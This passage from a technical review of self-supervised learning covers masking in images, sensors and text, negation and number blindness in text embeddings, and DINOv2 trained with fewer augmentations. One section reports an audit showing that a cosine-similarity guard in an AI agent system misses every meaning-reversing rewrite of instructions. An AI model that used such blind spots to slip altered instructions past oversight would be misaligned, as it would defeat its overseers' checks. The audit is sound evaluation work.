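All three scores peak at 75% masking. Kong and colleagues conclude that masking 90% leads to low-level features much as masking 10% does, but the table only partly supports this, because the encoder did better at 90% than at 50% on both recognition tasks.

They also varied the size of the hidden squares, keeping the proportion hidden at 75%. Linear-probe accuracy was 62.6% with squares 8 pixels wide, 69.0% with 16 and 73.3% with 32. The paper's text describes a decline at 32 pixels, but its table shows the best results there on all six test sets. Larger hidden regions don't always help. Kaiming He and colleagues got only 63.9% when they hid 75% of an image in large blocks, compared with 73.5% for scattered patches.

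Larger squares can make the encoder miss small details, which these accuracy figures don't measure. An object that lies within one square, like the switch, is always either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Widening the squares from 16 to 32 pixels therefore quadruples the area that an isolated object can cover without training pushing the encoder to record it.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

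A network can also predict the representation of a hidden region instead of its pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which does this. I-JEPA selects four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and gives an encoder a large region of the image with these blocks cut out. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the first one's, processes the whole image and produces representations of the four blocks. A small network predicts these from the first encoder's output, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. DINOv2's training also includes a loss on the representations of hidden patches.

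With labels for 1% of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 66.9% accuracy after this training, but 40.7% when the same method predicted pixels, despite longer training. The shape of the mask mattered more. With a smaller encoder, the four blocks gave 54.2%, while three other ways of masking gave between 15.5% and 20.2%.

The paper also used linear probes to count objects in rendered scenes and estimate their distance.

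| Encoder | Counting | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| I-JEPA | 86.7% | 72.4% |
| DINO | 86.6% | 53.4% |

Both masked methods did much better on distance than DINO, which learns from augmented views, and predicting pixels worked best for counting. The DINO encoder was smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

The switch on the wall causes an error that the encoder can't avoid when the target is pixels, but when the target is a learned representation, the error disappears if the representation leaves the switch out. Predicting representations can therefore favour dropping unpredictable details, whereas predicting pixels only gives the encoder no reason to keep them. Pictures generated from the I-JEPA predictor's output show the back of a bird or the top of a car in the correct pose, but the fine detail and backgrounds vary. This is only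 weak evidence that the encoder drops such details, because the predictor never receives the hidden region and couldn't reproduce them anyway.

Some unpredictable features do survive. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, studied networks that predict the representation of the next observation in a sequence. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features $S$ whose current values $Y_t(S)$ provide the most information about the same features' next values:

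$$\max_S\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

The maximum is taken only over sets of features that exactly fill the representation's capacity. In a simple version of the paper's main example, a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current colour. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move provides any information about its own next value. Together, though, the two features provide one bit about their next values, because the light's current colour predicts the cyclist's next move. An encoder with room for both can therefore benefit from keeping the light, even though nothing predicts the light itself.

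In experiments with artificial image sequences, the more an unpredictable feature helped predict other features, the easier it was to read from the representation. The theory also explains earlier failures. In one, a model of the game Pong encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another, the representation barely recorded a randomly changing cue that determined which action would earn a reward. The training task involved no reward, so the cue didn't help predict anything. A model could likewise miss a warning light if nothing else in the recordings depended on it.

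Researchers disagree about whether to abandon pixel prediction. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) accepts that pixel prediction can waste capacity on irrelevant variation but argues that it is premature to dismiss it. In a simple simulation with linear dynamics, an improved autoencoder outperformed a network that predicted representations. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) changes the predictor instead, replacing I-JEPA's single prediction with a model whose random variables can represent several possible contents for a hidden region.

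### Hiding names and dates in text

In text, designers can choose which words to hide based on their meaning. Salient span masking hides a name or date in each sentence, so the model has to learn facts to fill the gap. In *Salient Span Masking for Temporal Understanding*, Cole, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) compared this with hiding time expressions of all kinds, such as "next Monday" or "every 4 years". They took T5, a language model already trained to fill gaps in text, and trained it further on Wikipedia sentences.

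They then tested the models on four tasks: answering factual questions, answering questions whose answers depend on the date, judging whether durations and frequencies are plausible, and completing a dialogue by choosing the two valid time expressions from four options. They fine-tuned the models for the first three tasks but not for the dialogue task.

| Further training | Facts | Dated facts | Plausible times | Dialogues |
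|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 19.8% | 64.6% | 37.6% |
| Continuing ordinary text | 31.1% | 19.6% | 59.8% | 32.2% |
| Hidden names and dates | 34.6% | 23.1% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Hidden names only | 34.5% | 22.8% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Hidden time expressions | 32.7% | 21.2% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| Hidden names and time expressions | 35.2% | 24.6% | 68.5% | 76.1% |

Further training alone doesn't explain the gains, since training the model to continue ordinary text made it slightly worse. Hiding time expressions helped most with the dialogues, which closely resemble that training task. But after fine-tuning on dialogues, the original T5 did as well as any of the other models, at 84.5%.

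Hiding only names also improved results on tasks about time, and on dated facts it helped more than hiding time expressions did. Cole and colleagues found that 45% of the sentences with hidden names also contained a visible time expression, which could help the model predict the name. They therefore credit the choice of sentences more than the choice of hidden words. Training a model on the same sentences with random words hidden would test this directly, but the comparison doesn't include one. Either way, the training data reflects someone's judgement about which content matters. Names and dates seldom include a word like "not", for instance, so this kind of masking rarely requires a model to predict a negation.

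### Silencing whole channels

A sleep recording combines signals from many sensors, so masking can hide a stretch of time or an entire sensor. *OSF* (Shuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 166,500 hours of recordings with 12 channels for brain activity, eye movement, breathing, heart and muscles. Masking is used here as an augmentation to create views for SimCLR and DINO, and the network doesn't reconstruct the missing parts. Time masking blanks one continuous stretch covering 30% or 60% of each channel, while channel masking blanks half of the channels completely.

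Linear classifiers then identified sleep stages and episodes of shallow breathing (hypopnea) in recordings from a study not used in pretraining. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

| Masking | Stages, SimCLR | Hypopnea, SimCLR | Stages, DINO | Hypopnea, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 81.4 | 58.4 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Channels | 94.8 | 73.3 | 96.4 | 77.1 |
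| Both | 96.7 | 75.6 | 97.3 | 77.7 |

Feature suppression is a plausible explanation. With time masking alone, both views contain all 12 channels, so the encoder may be able to match them using a peculiarity of one sensor. When each view keeps a random half of the channels, both contain a given sensor only a quarter of the time. The encoder then benefits from features that appear in several channels, as sleep stages do. But the advantage of channel masking may be specific to training that compares views. A masked autoencoder scored 96.5 on sleep stages and 77.6 on hypopnea, close to the best results in the table.

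Shuai and colleagues want encoders to tolerate missing channels because home recordings often lack brain signals. An existing sleep model became much worse at identifying sleep stages when they silenced the brain channels, and much worse at identifying hypopnea when they silenced the breathing channels. Pretraining can remedy only part of this, since no encoder can recover what the sensors didn't record. Tolerance could also be a disadvantage for detecting loose sensors.

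In radio signals, masking time worked better than masking antennas for estimating a transmitter's direction. Kanu, Eshaghbeigi and Abou-Zeid (2025), in *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning*, trained MoCo-v3 on signals from four receiving antennas, then used the frozen encoder to estimate the direction. The average error was 7.43° when they masked random stretches of time during pretraining and 8.94° when they masked random antennas. Direction shows up in small differences between the antennas' signals, so masking an antenna probably removes some of the evidence for it.

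Without augmentation, the error was 30.43°, presumably because matching two identical views teaches an encoder very little. But a frozen network with random weights had an error of 8.93° with a two-layer classifier. An encoder pretrained with both augmentations reached 4.28° with the same kind of classifier, so pretraining helped in that comparison. The results for single augmentations may come from a simpler classifier, so it isn't clear how much each augmentation contributes.

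### Augmentations inside a masked autoencoder

*Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with augmented views. The method creates two views of an image using different random crops, flips and other alterations, then masks each view separately. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each visible patch and one summary of the whole view. The method then swaps the summaries, so the decoder fills the gaps in each view using that view's visible patches and the other view's summary. A summary is therefore useful only if it describes something that both views share. In a variant, Half-Swingers, the decoder uses one view's summary for both views.

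The gains over an ordinary masked autoencoder depend on the test. After 800 passes through ImageNet, the ordinary autoencoder matched handwritten Omniglot characters to single examples with 48% accuracy, compared with 83% for full swapping and 77% for Half-Swingers. Half-Swingers also scored 4.2 points higher than the ordinary autoencoder at classifying ImageNet photographs by the labels of the most similar training images. With a linear probe, however, the ordinary autoencoder reached 65.0%, Half-Swingers 63.9% and full swapping 54.2%.

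To check whether the difference between views matters, Fuller and colleagues gave both views the same augmentation and varied only the masks. For Half-Swingers, ImageNet accuracy measured by similarity of summaries fell from 50.3% to 12.1%. But after the whole network was fine-tuned, full swapping with shared augmentation reached 82.0%, the best accuracy of the variants compared. Poor results from a frozen encoder therefore don't rule out good ones after retraining. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen a similar effect with the original masked autoencoder, where retraining only the last of 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%.

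Fuller and colleagues also used the InfoNCE loss to measure how well 81 encoders could match two views of the same photograph among 50,000 candidates. An encoder that scored all candidates as equally similar would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. The average loss was 10.4 for ordinary masked autoencoders, 7.8 for full swapping and 7.1 for Half-Swingers. Encoders with a lower loss generally did better on the ten kinds of test. The link was strongest for finding pictures of the same object and recognising individual animals, and weakest for ImageNet categories, specialised images and tasks about the structure of a scene.

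This loss measures invariance imperfectly, because it also falls when an encoder separates different photographs more clearly. An encoder can therefore have a low loss and still record differences between views. For example, swapping summaries didn't remove information about position. On screens from three simple games, linear readouts of the game's state, such as a character's height, had on average 64% less error with full swapping than with the ordinary autoencoder.

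In a final experiment, the researchers continued training a Half-Swingers encoder but exchanged summaries between each ImageNet photograph and its most similar neighbour instead of between two views of the same photograph.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Fungi | 23.6% | 27.8% |
| Individual animals | 18.8% | 18.4% |
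| Handwritten characters | 77.3% | 70.0% |

Neighbouring photographs often show the same kind of thing but rarely the same individual, so details that distinguish individuals no longer help the decoder. The encoder became better at recognising kinds and slightly worse at recognising individual animals. Its performance fell most on handwritten characters, which differ only in their strokes and were absent from its training data.

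## Paraphrase, word dropping and negation in text embeddings

Alterations for text are hard to choose because one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a small change to a photograph seldom changes what it shows. Designers have made positive pairs by deleting or reordering words, substituting synonyms, translating a sentence into another language and back, and collecting sentences that people consider equivalent.

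### Two dropout masks on one sentence

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, found that an encoder can learn better from pairs whose wording doesn't differ at all. They rely on dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. A step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 64 sentences from Wikipedia.
2. It passes each sentence through the encoder twice. Dropout removes a different random 10% of the internal values each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly.
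3. The InfoNCE loss treats the two embeddings of each sentence as a positive pair.

The encoder starts as BERT, a masked language model. To compare ways of making training pairs, Gao and colleagues used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarity of the embeddings, multiplied by 100.

| Difference between the two views | STS-B |
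|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| 10% of the length cropped | 77.8 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| 30% of words deleted | 68.2 |
| 15% of words replaced by BERT's guesses | 62.2 |

The two views do need to differ. The score was 71.1 without dropout and 43.6 with the same dropout mask for both views. In both cases, the two embeddings of a sentence are identical and already match perfectly, so the loss can only push different sentences apart. In these runs, the embeddings of sentences with similar meanings moved apart too.

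The supervised version of SimCSE uses sentence pairs produced by people or by translation software. Some come from datasets in which annotators read a sentence and wrote one that must be true if the first is (an entailment) and another that must be false (a contradiction).

| Positive pairs | STS-B |
|---|---|
| Back-translated paraphrases | 78.7 |
| Captions of the same photograph | 81.4 |
| Question pairs from Quora | 81.8 |
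| Sentence and entailment | 84.9 |
| Sentence and contradiction | 77.6 |
| Sentence and entailment, with the contradiction as a negative | 86.2 |

Back-translation did worse than dropout alone. Gao and colleagues point out that entailments share fewer words with the original sentence than back-translations do (39% versus 55%), so an encoder can't match them to the original as easily by shared words.

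Oddly, the encoder in the fifth row, which was trained to treat contradictory sentences as equivalent, still beat one trained with word deletion. Contradictory sentences usually concern the same topic, and matching topics evidently counts for a lot in STS-B scores. A designer who picks augmentations by those scores could therefore easily overlook the loss of negation.

### A valve that is or is not open

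"The valve is open" and "the valve is not open" share four of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.8. "Fluid can pass through the valve" is a fair paraphrase of the first sentence, but the two share only two of eight words, an overlap of 0.25. An encoder that mostly compares words will place the contradiction closer than the paraphrase. How much training corrects this depends on the pairs:

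- Deleting a random word from "the valve is not open" removes "not" one time in five. The loss then rewards the encoder for representing the sentence and its opposite alike.
- Reordering keeps the "not" but can move it. "The valve is not open and the pump is running" contains the same words as "the valve is open and the pump is not running".
- Letting a language model refill a masked word can turn "not open" into "now open", which fits the grammar just as well.
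- Dropout leaves "not" in both views, and an accurate paraphrase or back-translation preserves its meaning. These pairs don't train the encoder to ignore negation. But the other sentences in a random batch are probably not about valves, so the topic is enough to find the right partner and the encoder gains little by recording the negation.
- If the batch includes the contradiction as a negative, the topic is no longer enough.

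The fourth case is a form of feature suppression. Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to its paraphrase, 0.95 to its negation and 0.10 to each of 63 unrelated sentences. With a temperature of 0.1 and only the unrelated sentences as negatives, the model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.98, and the loss is 0.02. Adding the negation as a contradictory negative lowers the probability to 0.37 and raises the loss to 0.98. The encoder can now greatly reduce its loss by separating "open" from "not open".

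### Meaning and wording in tests of negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose embedding models on sentence pairs from STS-B. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence's embedding was closer to that of its negation or that of the second sentence. When people had rated the original pair as nearly equivalent, the second sentence was closer in 77% of cases. When they had rated the pair as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer in 52%.

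A harder test combines negation with antonyms, so that "not open" should match "closed". The models had to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates. Two older encoders scored 33%, the same as guessing, while the eight newer ones averaged 59%. A 7-billion-parameter embedding model built on the language model Qwen2 reached 82%.

Cao then showed that the embeddings held more information about negation than ordinary cosine similarity uses. For each number $k$ in the embedding, he calculated $\bar v_k$, the average amount by which that number favours the paraphrase over the negation. He gave the numbers weights proportional to

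$$e^{a \bar v_k}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With weights learned from 200 examples, average accuracy on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%, although the encoders themselves hadn't changed. A user who knows that negation matters can therefore recover some of it from a frozen encoder.

Embedding models also miss changes other than negation. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, edited the graphs and turned them back into text. It kept only the edited sentences that another model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. The table shows how often 29 embedding models placed the edited sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

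| Edit | Errors |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader term | 8.7% |

In one source of sentences, the paraphrases used nearly the same words as the originals, and many models scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. In the other, the paraphrases used more varied wording, and the best model scored 0.80. The edited sentences stayed close to the originals in both sources, so the models probably made more errors on the second because its paraphrases were less like the originals.

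Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effects of wording and meaning. He wrote ten base sentences for each of two tasks and gave each sentence four variants, covering every combination of same or opposite meaning and close or distant wording. People naturally write reversals in close wording and restatements in distant wording. When he compared those two variants, the nine encoder set-ups appeared to do worse than chance at distinguishing meaning. In 13 of 18 comparisons, every reversal scored as more similar to its base sentence than any restatement did.

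When paraphrases and reversals were matched for closeness of wording, the two best set-ups ranked paraphrases above reversals quite reliably, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.79 and 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5). Some of the apparent failure to detect negation therefore comes from tests that don't control for wording. But wording isn't matched in natural text, so users still face the errors found in the unbalanced comparison. The scores are rough because each combination had only ten pairs.

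A harmless rewording can change a sentence's embedding more than negation does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" lowered the cosine similarity with the original to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98.

### Matching a number and comparing numbers

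Embedding models can tell a paraphrase's source from a contradictory sentence when the paraphrase preserves the fact that differs between them. *MOLDCAST* (2026) uses pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that reversed the verdict on some claim. Its queries are back-translations of these sentences that keep every number and capitalised word. In 61% of the test queries, the edit had changed a number. Cosine similarity ranked the contradictory sentence above the query's own source only 1.2% of the time. However, a model can succeed here by matching "2019" to "2019" without understanding either sentence.

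Comparing the size of two numbers is much harder. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, for instance 20% and 5%. An embedding model was correct if it placed the question closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing numbers, accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8. For four-digit numbers, the average was exactly 50%.

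Deng and colleagues conclude that the embeddings fail to preserve numerical details. However, the test also requires the embeddings to place "over 15%" nearer to 20% than to 5%, which is difficult to capture in a single similarity score, so an embedding could contain the number and still fail. A search of an industrial log for readings "above 200" might therefore return the wrong entries even if a classifier trained on the same embeddings could find the right ones.

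### Pairs, training data and architecture

Retraining one encoder with different pairs gives the clearest evidence that the choice of pairs matters. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) started from MPNet, an encoder already trained on about a billion sentence pairs. They used a language model to rewrite 31,000 sentences, negating each in four ways and hedging it in two. For "I will go to school", a negative might be "I will not go to school" and a positive "I will probably go to school". The researchers then continued contrastive training on these sentences.

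NevIR is a benchmark in which each item has two documents that differ in a negation and two questions, one for each document. A model must rank the documents correctly for both questions, so guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document both times and scores close to zero. MPNet scored 8.1% on NevIR before the extra training and 40.6% after it. The similarity between its embeddings of "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

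The average retrieval score on a broad set of benchmarks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Separating opposing statements helps with negation but can hurt general search, because someone searching for everything about a topic may want documents on both sides.

This training also treats "the valve is probably open" as equivalent to "the valve is open", which would be a poor choice for an encoder that has to check how certain a report is. Truong and colleagues note that their benchmarks don't explicitly measure hedging, so the effect on that distinction is uncertain.

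The variety of the data matters too. When the researchers combined the new hedged positives with the source dataset's original negatives, the NevIR score was only 9.8%. Those negatives contained simple negations, mostly made by adding "not" to the main verb. With the original positives and the more varied negations, the score was 35.7%. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, likewise report that models learn NevIR faster from data balanced across types of negation. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) similarly prompts a language model to reverse an argument's stance without relying only on "not", while keeping at least 90% of the words.

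More training data on a subject doesn't necessarily help embedding models with numbers. Deng and colleagues found no clear gain from further training on financial text, and results weren't consistently better for numbers that seemed more frequent in training. They suspect that training on sentence-level similarity is the main cause of the errors, but they didn't vary the training pairs to test this.

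Architecture separately limits how well embedding models handle negation. An embedding model must compress each text into one list of numbers without access to the text it will be compared with. A cross-encoder processes the question and document together, so it can check whether a "not" in one agrees with the other, but this takes more computation because it must process every pair. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues found that only cross-encoders and large language models used to reorder whole lists did reasonably well on both NevIR and a second negation benchmark. When they trained models on one benchmark, only the cross-encoder improved reliably on the other. The original *NevIR* study (2023) had concluded that cross-encoders were necessary for good results on negation, though not sufficient.

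The models in such comparisons often also differ in size and training. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 74% on NevIR without the special negation training, but it is many times larger than MPNet. Models that read both texts together can also fail. Frias tried replacing cosine similarity with a cross-encoder trained to detect contradictions. The cross-encoder's area under the ROC curve was 0.83 on the first set of edited instructions but 0.53 on a second set written separately.

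Embedding models seem to have difficulty with numbers partly because they must fit a whole sentence into one embedding. Deng and colleagues embedded a sentence about a shareholder 1,000 times, changing only the size of the holding. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had almost identical embeddings, while the embeddings of the numbers alone differed more. Most models also did better on questions that contained little besides the numbers. Splitting long numbers into pieces before processing may add to the difficulty, but writing the numbers as words helped only slightly.

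### Search engines and similarity thresholds

Some software uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning. Frias audited a guard in a working AI agent system that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. He tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug". The guard missed all 56, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. It also raised no alarm on 15 faithful rewrites.

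Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Even when Frias chose it using the test data, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and faithful rewrites, stayed below 0.58. The guard did worst on weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, which usually scored as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did. On negations, it performed close to chance. A rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap reached 0.75 on the data used to check the first version of the guard, but only 0.53 on separately written instructions.

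Frias also tried ready-made components with their usual thresholds. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, has a filter that removes redundant documents. When two documents disagreed, the filter discarded one of them 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. The discarded document might be the only warning that the other is wrong. These figures come from one project's small test sets, and they don't cover filters for harmful content, which may use embeddings differently.

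Embedding-based search has the same problem when looking for opposing evidence. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo (2026) built a biomedical question-answering system that had to find studies contradicting a claim. Embedding-based retrieval reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, roughly the score a system would get if its first correct result always ranked 43rd. Sahoo switched to BM25, a much older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query.

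Another recent comparison also favours BM25, but it is harder to interpret. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse single claims in documents, producing about 63,000 pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original above the edited version in 84% of pairs. Two current embedding models, from the Qwen3 and Jina families, did so in 58% and 56%. The researchers conclude that the embedding models can't reliably tell a document from its negated version. But the queries are general topics, so the original needn't be the better match, and BM25 may score it higher only because the edit removed a query word.

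### Embeddings of style

Designers can also reverse the usual choice and train an encoder to ignore what a text says. *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings* (2025) states the aim as giving two sentences nearly equal embeddings if and only if they have the same style. "The valve is open" and "the valve is not open" would then get nearly equal embeddings, while "valve's open, mate" would get a different one.

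*StyleDistance* (2024) trains on triplets of an anchor text $a$, a positive $p$ in the same style and a negative $n$ in a different one. The loss for each triplet is

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + 0.1\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least 0.1. In natural text, style and subject often go together (legal prose tends to be about law), so an encoder could solve the task by recognising subjects. *StyleDistance* therefore adds synthetic texts that express the same content in different styles. The encoder can't distinguish these texts by subject, which the researchers expected would discourage it from representing content. To train an encoder to recognise authorship, a designer could similarly use two texts by one writer on unrelated subjects as a positive pair.

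### Rephrased text in pretraining data

Most large language models learn by predicting the next word, which does not require them to represent paraphrases alike. The loss compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and never compares the representations of two wordings. It also rewards the model for distinguishing "the valve is open" from "the valve is not open", because different sentences tend to follow them. A language model loses this protection against ignoring such distinctions if contrastive training later turns it into an embedding model.

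Paraphrases can still enter next-word pretraining through the data. Developers use language models to rewrite documents and then train on the results, partly so that a model can retrieve a fact when a question words it differently from the source. For example, *KItCAT* (2026), a study of ways to add knowledge to language models, uses a prompt to have a model change a document's vocabulary, sentence structure and style while keeping every fact, all specific details and the intended tone. Nine further prompts each specify a different style, which may be hard to reconcile with keeping the tone.

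*RePro* (2025) trains a rephrasing model with rewards for both faithfulness and quality, since a model rewarded only for faithfulness would copy its input. The model's rephrasings led to a better overall benchmark score than adding question-and-answer pairs written by a much stronger model. The question-and-answer pairs did help with reading comprehension and world knowledge, so phrasing facts as questions seems to make them easier for a model to use when answering questions.

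Sometimes the purpose of a paraphrase is to change the tone. *BeyondWeb* (2025) raised the share of conversational text in pretraining data from 3.67% to as much as 50%. This improved results on later tasks by up to 0.9 percentage points, with little further gain once the share passed 20%.

Scores like these can't show what rewriting removes. If "the valve may have failed, according to the operator" becomes "the valve failed", a model trained on the new sentence could still answer most questions about the valve. But if the rewrite replaces the original, the model never sees the hedge or the attribution. A rewriting model may not preserve tone even when asked to, and it is unclear how much tone, hedging and attribution survive on average.

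Consistency training, which researchers applied to language models in 2025, trains a model to respond to a reworded or padded prompt as it would to the original, for instance when a user adds flattery or states a preferred answer. This imposes an invariance between prompts, but during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. As with augmentations, whoever writes the altered prompts decides what the model should ignore. If an added phrase contains a relevant fact about the user, ignoring it could make the answer worse.

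## DINOv2 trained with fewer augmentations, tested on X-rays and traffic signs

Most image encoders described so far learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs or smaller collections. An encoder trained on a hundred million images might depend less on augmentations, because its data already shows objects in many colours and sizes. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues tested this in *You Don't Need Data Augmentation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) by training DINOv2 with fewer augmentations on 1 million to 140 million images. With the most data, training the encoder to match differently coloured views added only 0.4 points to its ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on traffic signs varied far more between the versions.

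### Four ways to prepare the views

DINOv2 trains two networks, a student and a teacher. The student learns to give the same output for one crop of an image as the teacher gives for another. It also learns to predict the teacher's representations of patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

Moutakanni and colleagues kept this method and changed only how the program prepares the views:

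- **Original:** The program cuts out pieces of different sizes, resizes them and changes the colours of each view independently.
- **Shared:** It draws one set of colour changes for each image and applies it to all the views.
- **Resized crops:** It crops and resizes but doesn't change colours.
- **Plain crops:** It cuts out pieces without resizing them.

Suppose a photograph shows a red stop sign. In the original setting, the sign might be orange in one view and purple in another, and the loss rewards the encoder for representing the two alike. In the shared setting, the sign might be orange in every view this time and purple in every view the next time the program draws the photograph. The encoder sees just as many colours but never has to match an orange sign to a purple one. (Xiao and colleagues' control with shared rotations follows the same logic.)

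The shared setting lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points with about 1 million training images, by 1.0 point with 14 million and by 0.4 points with 140 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset. A recoloured photograph is somewhat like a new one, and new photographs help less when the dataset is already very large. If augmentations worked mainly by making the encoder invariant, the shared setting should have lowered accuracy much more.

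Such a small gap is surprising, because sharing the colour changes between views also brings back the colour shortcut that SimCLR's designers wanted to block. DINOv2 may resist this shortcut because predicting hidden patches requires other features too. The experiments therefore don't show that SimCLR would work without independent colour changes. Moutakanni and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the main limitation is that it may not generalise to other methods.

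More data narrowed the gap between training with and without augmentations, but larger models widened it. This fits the idea that augmentations effectively enlarge the dataset, since larger networks usually need more varied data. A developer who enlarges both the model and the dataset can't assume that augmentations will stop mattering.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and sensitivity to colour

A shrinking gap on ImageNet means that the original recipe's training for invariance has become less useful for classifying objects. An encoder trained with that recipe may still discard as much information as before. It could lose a good deal of colour information with little effect on ImageNet accuracy, just as strong colour jitter improved SimCLR's average performance while harming its recognition of flowers.

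The similarity between representations of augmented views measures invariance more directly. The table shows it alongside accuracy on a set of traffic signs.

| Setting | Similarity of augmented views | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 80.3% |
| Shared colour changes | 0.64 | 78.9% |
| Resized crops | 0.58 | 76.3% |
| Plain crops | 0.56 | 85.1% |

The original recipe makes the encoder only moderately less sensitive to the alterations. About half of the difference in sensitivity between resized crops and the original recipe appears even when all views of an image get the same colour changes, so that the loss never compares differently coloured views. Training on more varied colours seems to make an encoder somewhat less sensitive to them, even when the loss doesn't explicitly reward this. Someone who wants an encoder that is sensitive to colour may therefore need to limit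 the colour changes as well as keep them the same across views.

### Traffic signs, logos and chest X-rays

Training with colour changes improved the recognition of traffic signs, even though colour helps distinguish a warning from an instruction. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the views of an image shared the same colour changes, and by another 2.6 when colours were left unchanged. The shape and symbol of a sign may be enough to identify it, in which case the encoder would benefit from more varied training images and lose little by being less sensitive to colour.

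Removing the resizing then raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Plain crops scored 4.8 points higher than the original recipe, with about a quarter fewer errors. A developer who looked only at ImageNet, where the differences were small, would have missed this.

For logos, however, plain crops lowered accuracy. This may be because logos appear in photographs at many sizes, whereas the traffic-sign images are cut out closely around each sign. Resizing would then teach the model to recognize things at different sizes, which helps with logos but isn't needed for signs. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and resizing also changes how sharp and how large small details appear. The results do show that removing an augmentation can help one task and harm another, even in a model trained at this scale.

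On chest X-rays, the encoders trained with fewer augmentations scored between 0.3 points below and 2.5 points above the original. These results give little reason to worry that using fewer augmentations harms medical uses. They don't show how well any of these encoders would detect an unusual exposure or a scan labelled with the wrong side, which a quality check might need to do.

Moutakanni and colleagues report no error bars. They say they didn't see enough variability in their results to justify repeating the training, which took 27 hours on 40 graphics processors for every 125,000 steps.

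A smaller study gives a rough idea of how much separate runs can differ. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameters and Data Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Wagner, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) trained SimSiam encoders on small images with five random seeds. Their averages had standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4 points, which implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.9 points. A larger model tested on more images probably varies less. Even so, the loss of 0.3 points on X-rays could easily be due to chance, and perhaps the gap of 0.4 points on ImageNet could be too, but the change of 8.8 points on traffic signs is much harder to explain that way.

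Wagner and colleagues also compared tuning the augmentations with tuning other training settings, such as the learning rate. On photographs of skin lesions, tuning the augmentations raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.2%, and a more flexible search over groups of augmentations raised it to 68.0%. Tuning the other settings gave 66.5%. The gains are modest, but the choice of augmentations mattered more than the other settings on all three of their datasets.

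### Caterpillars, crocodiles and handwriting

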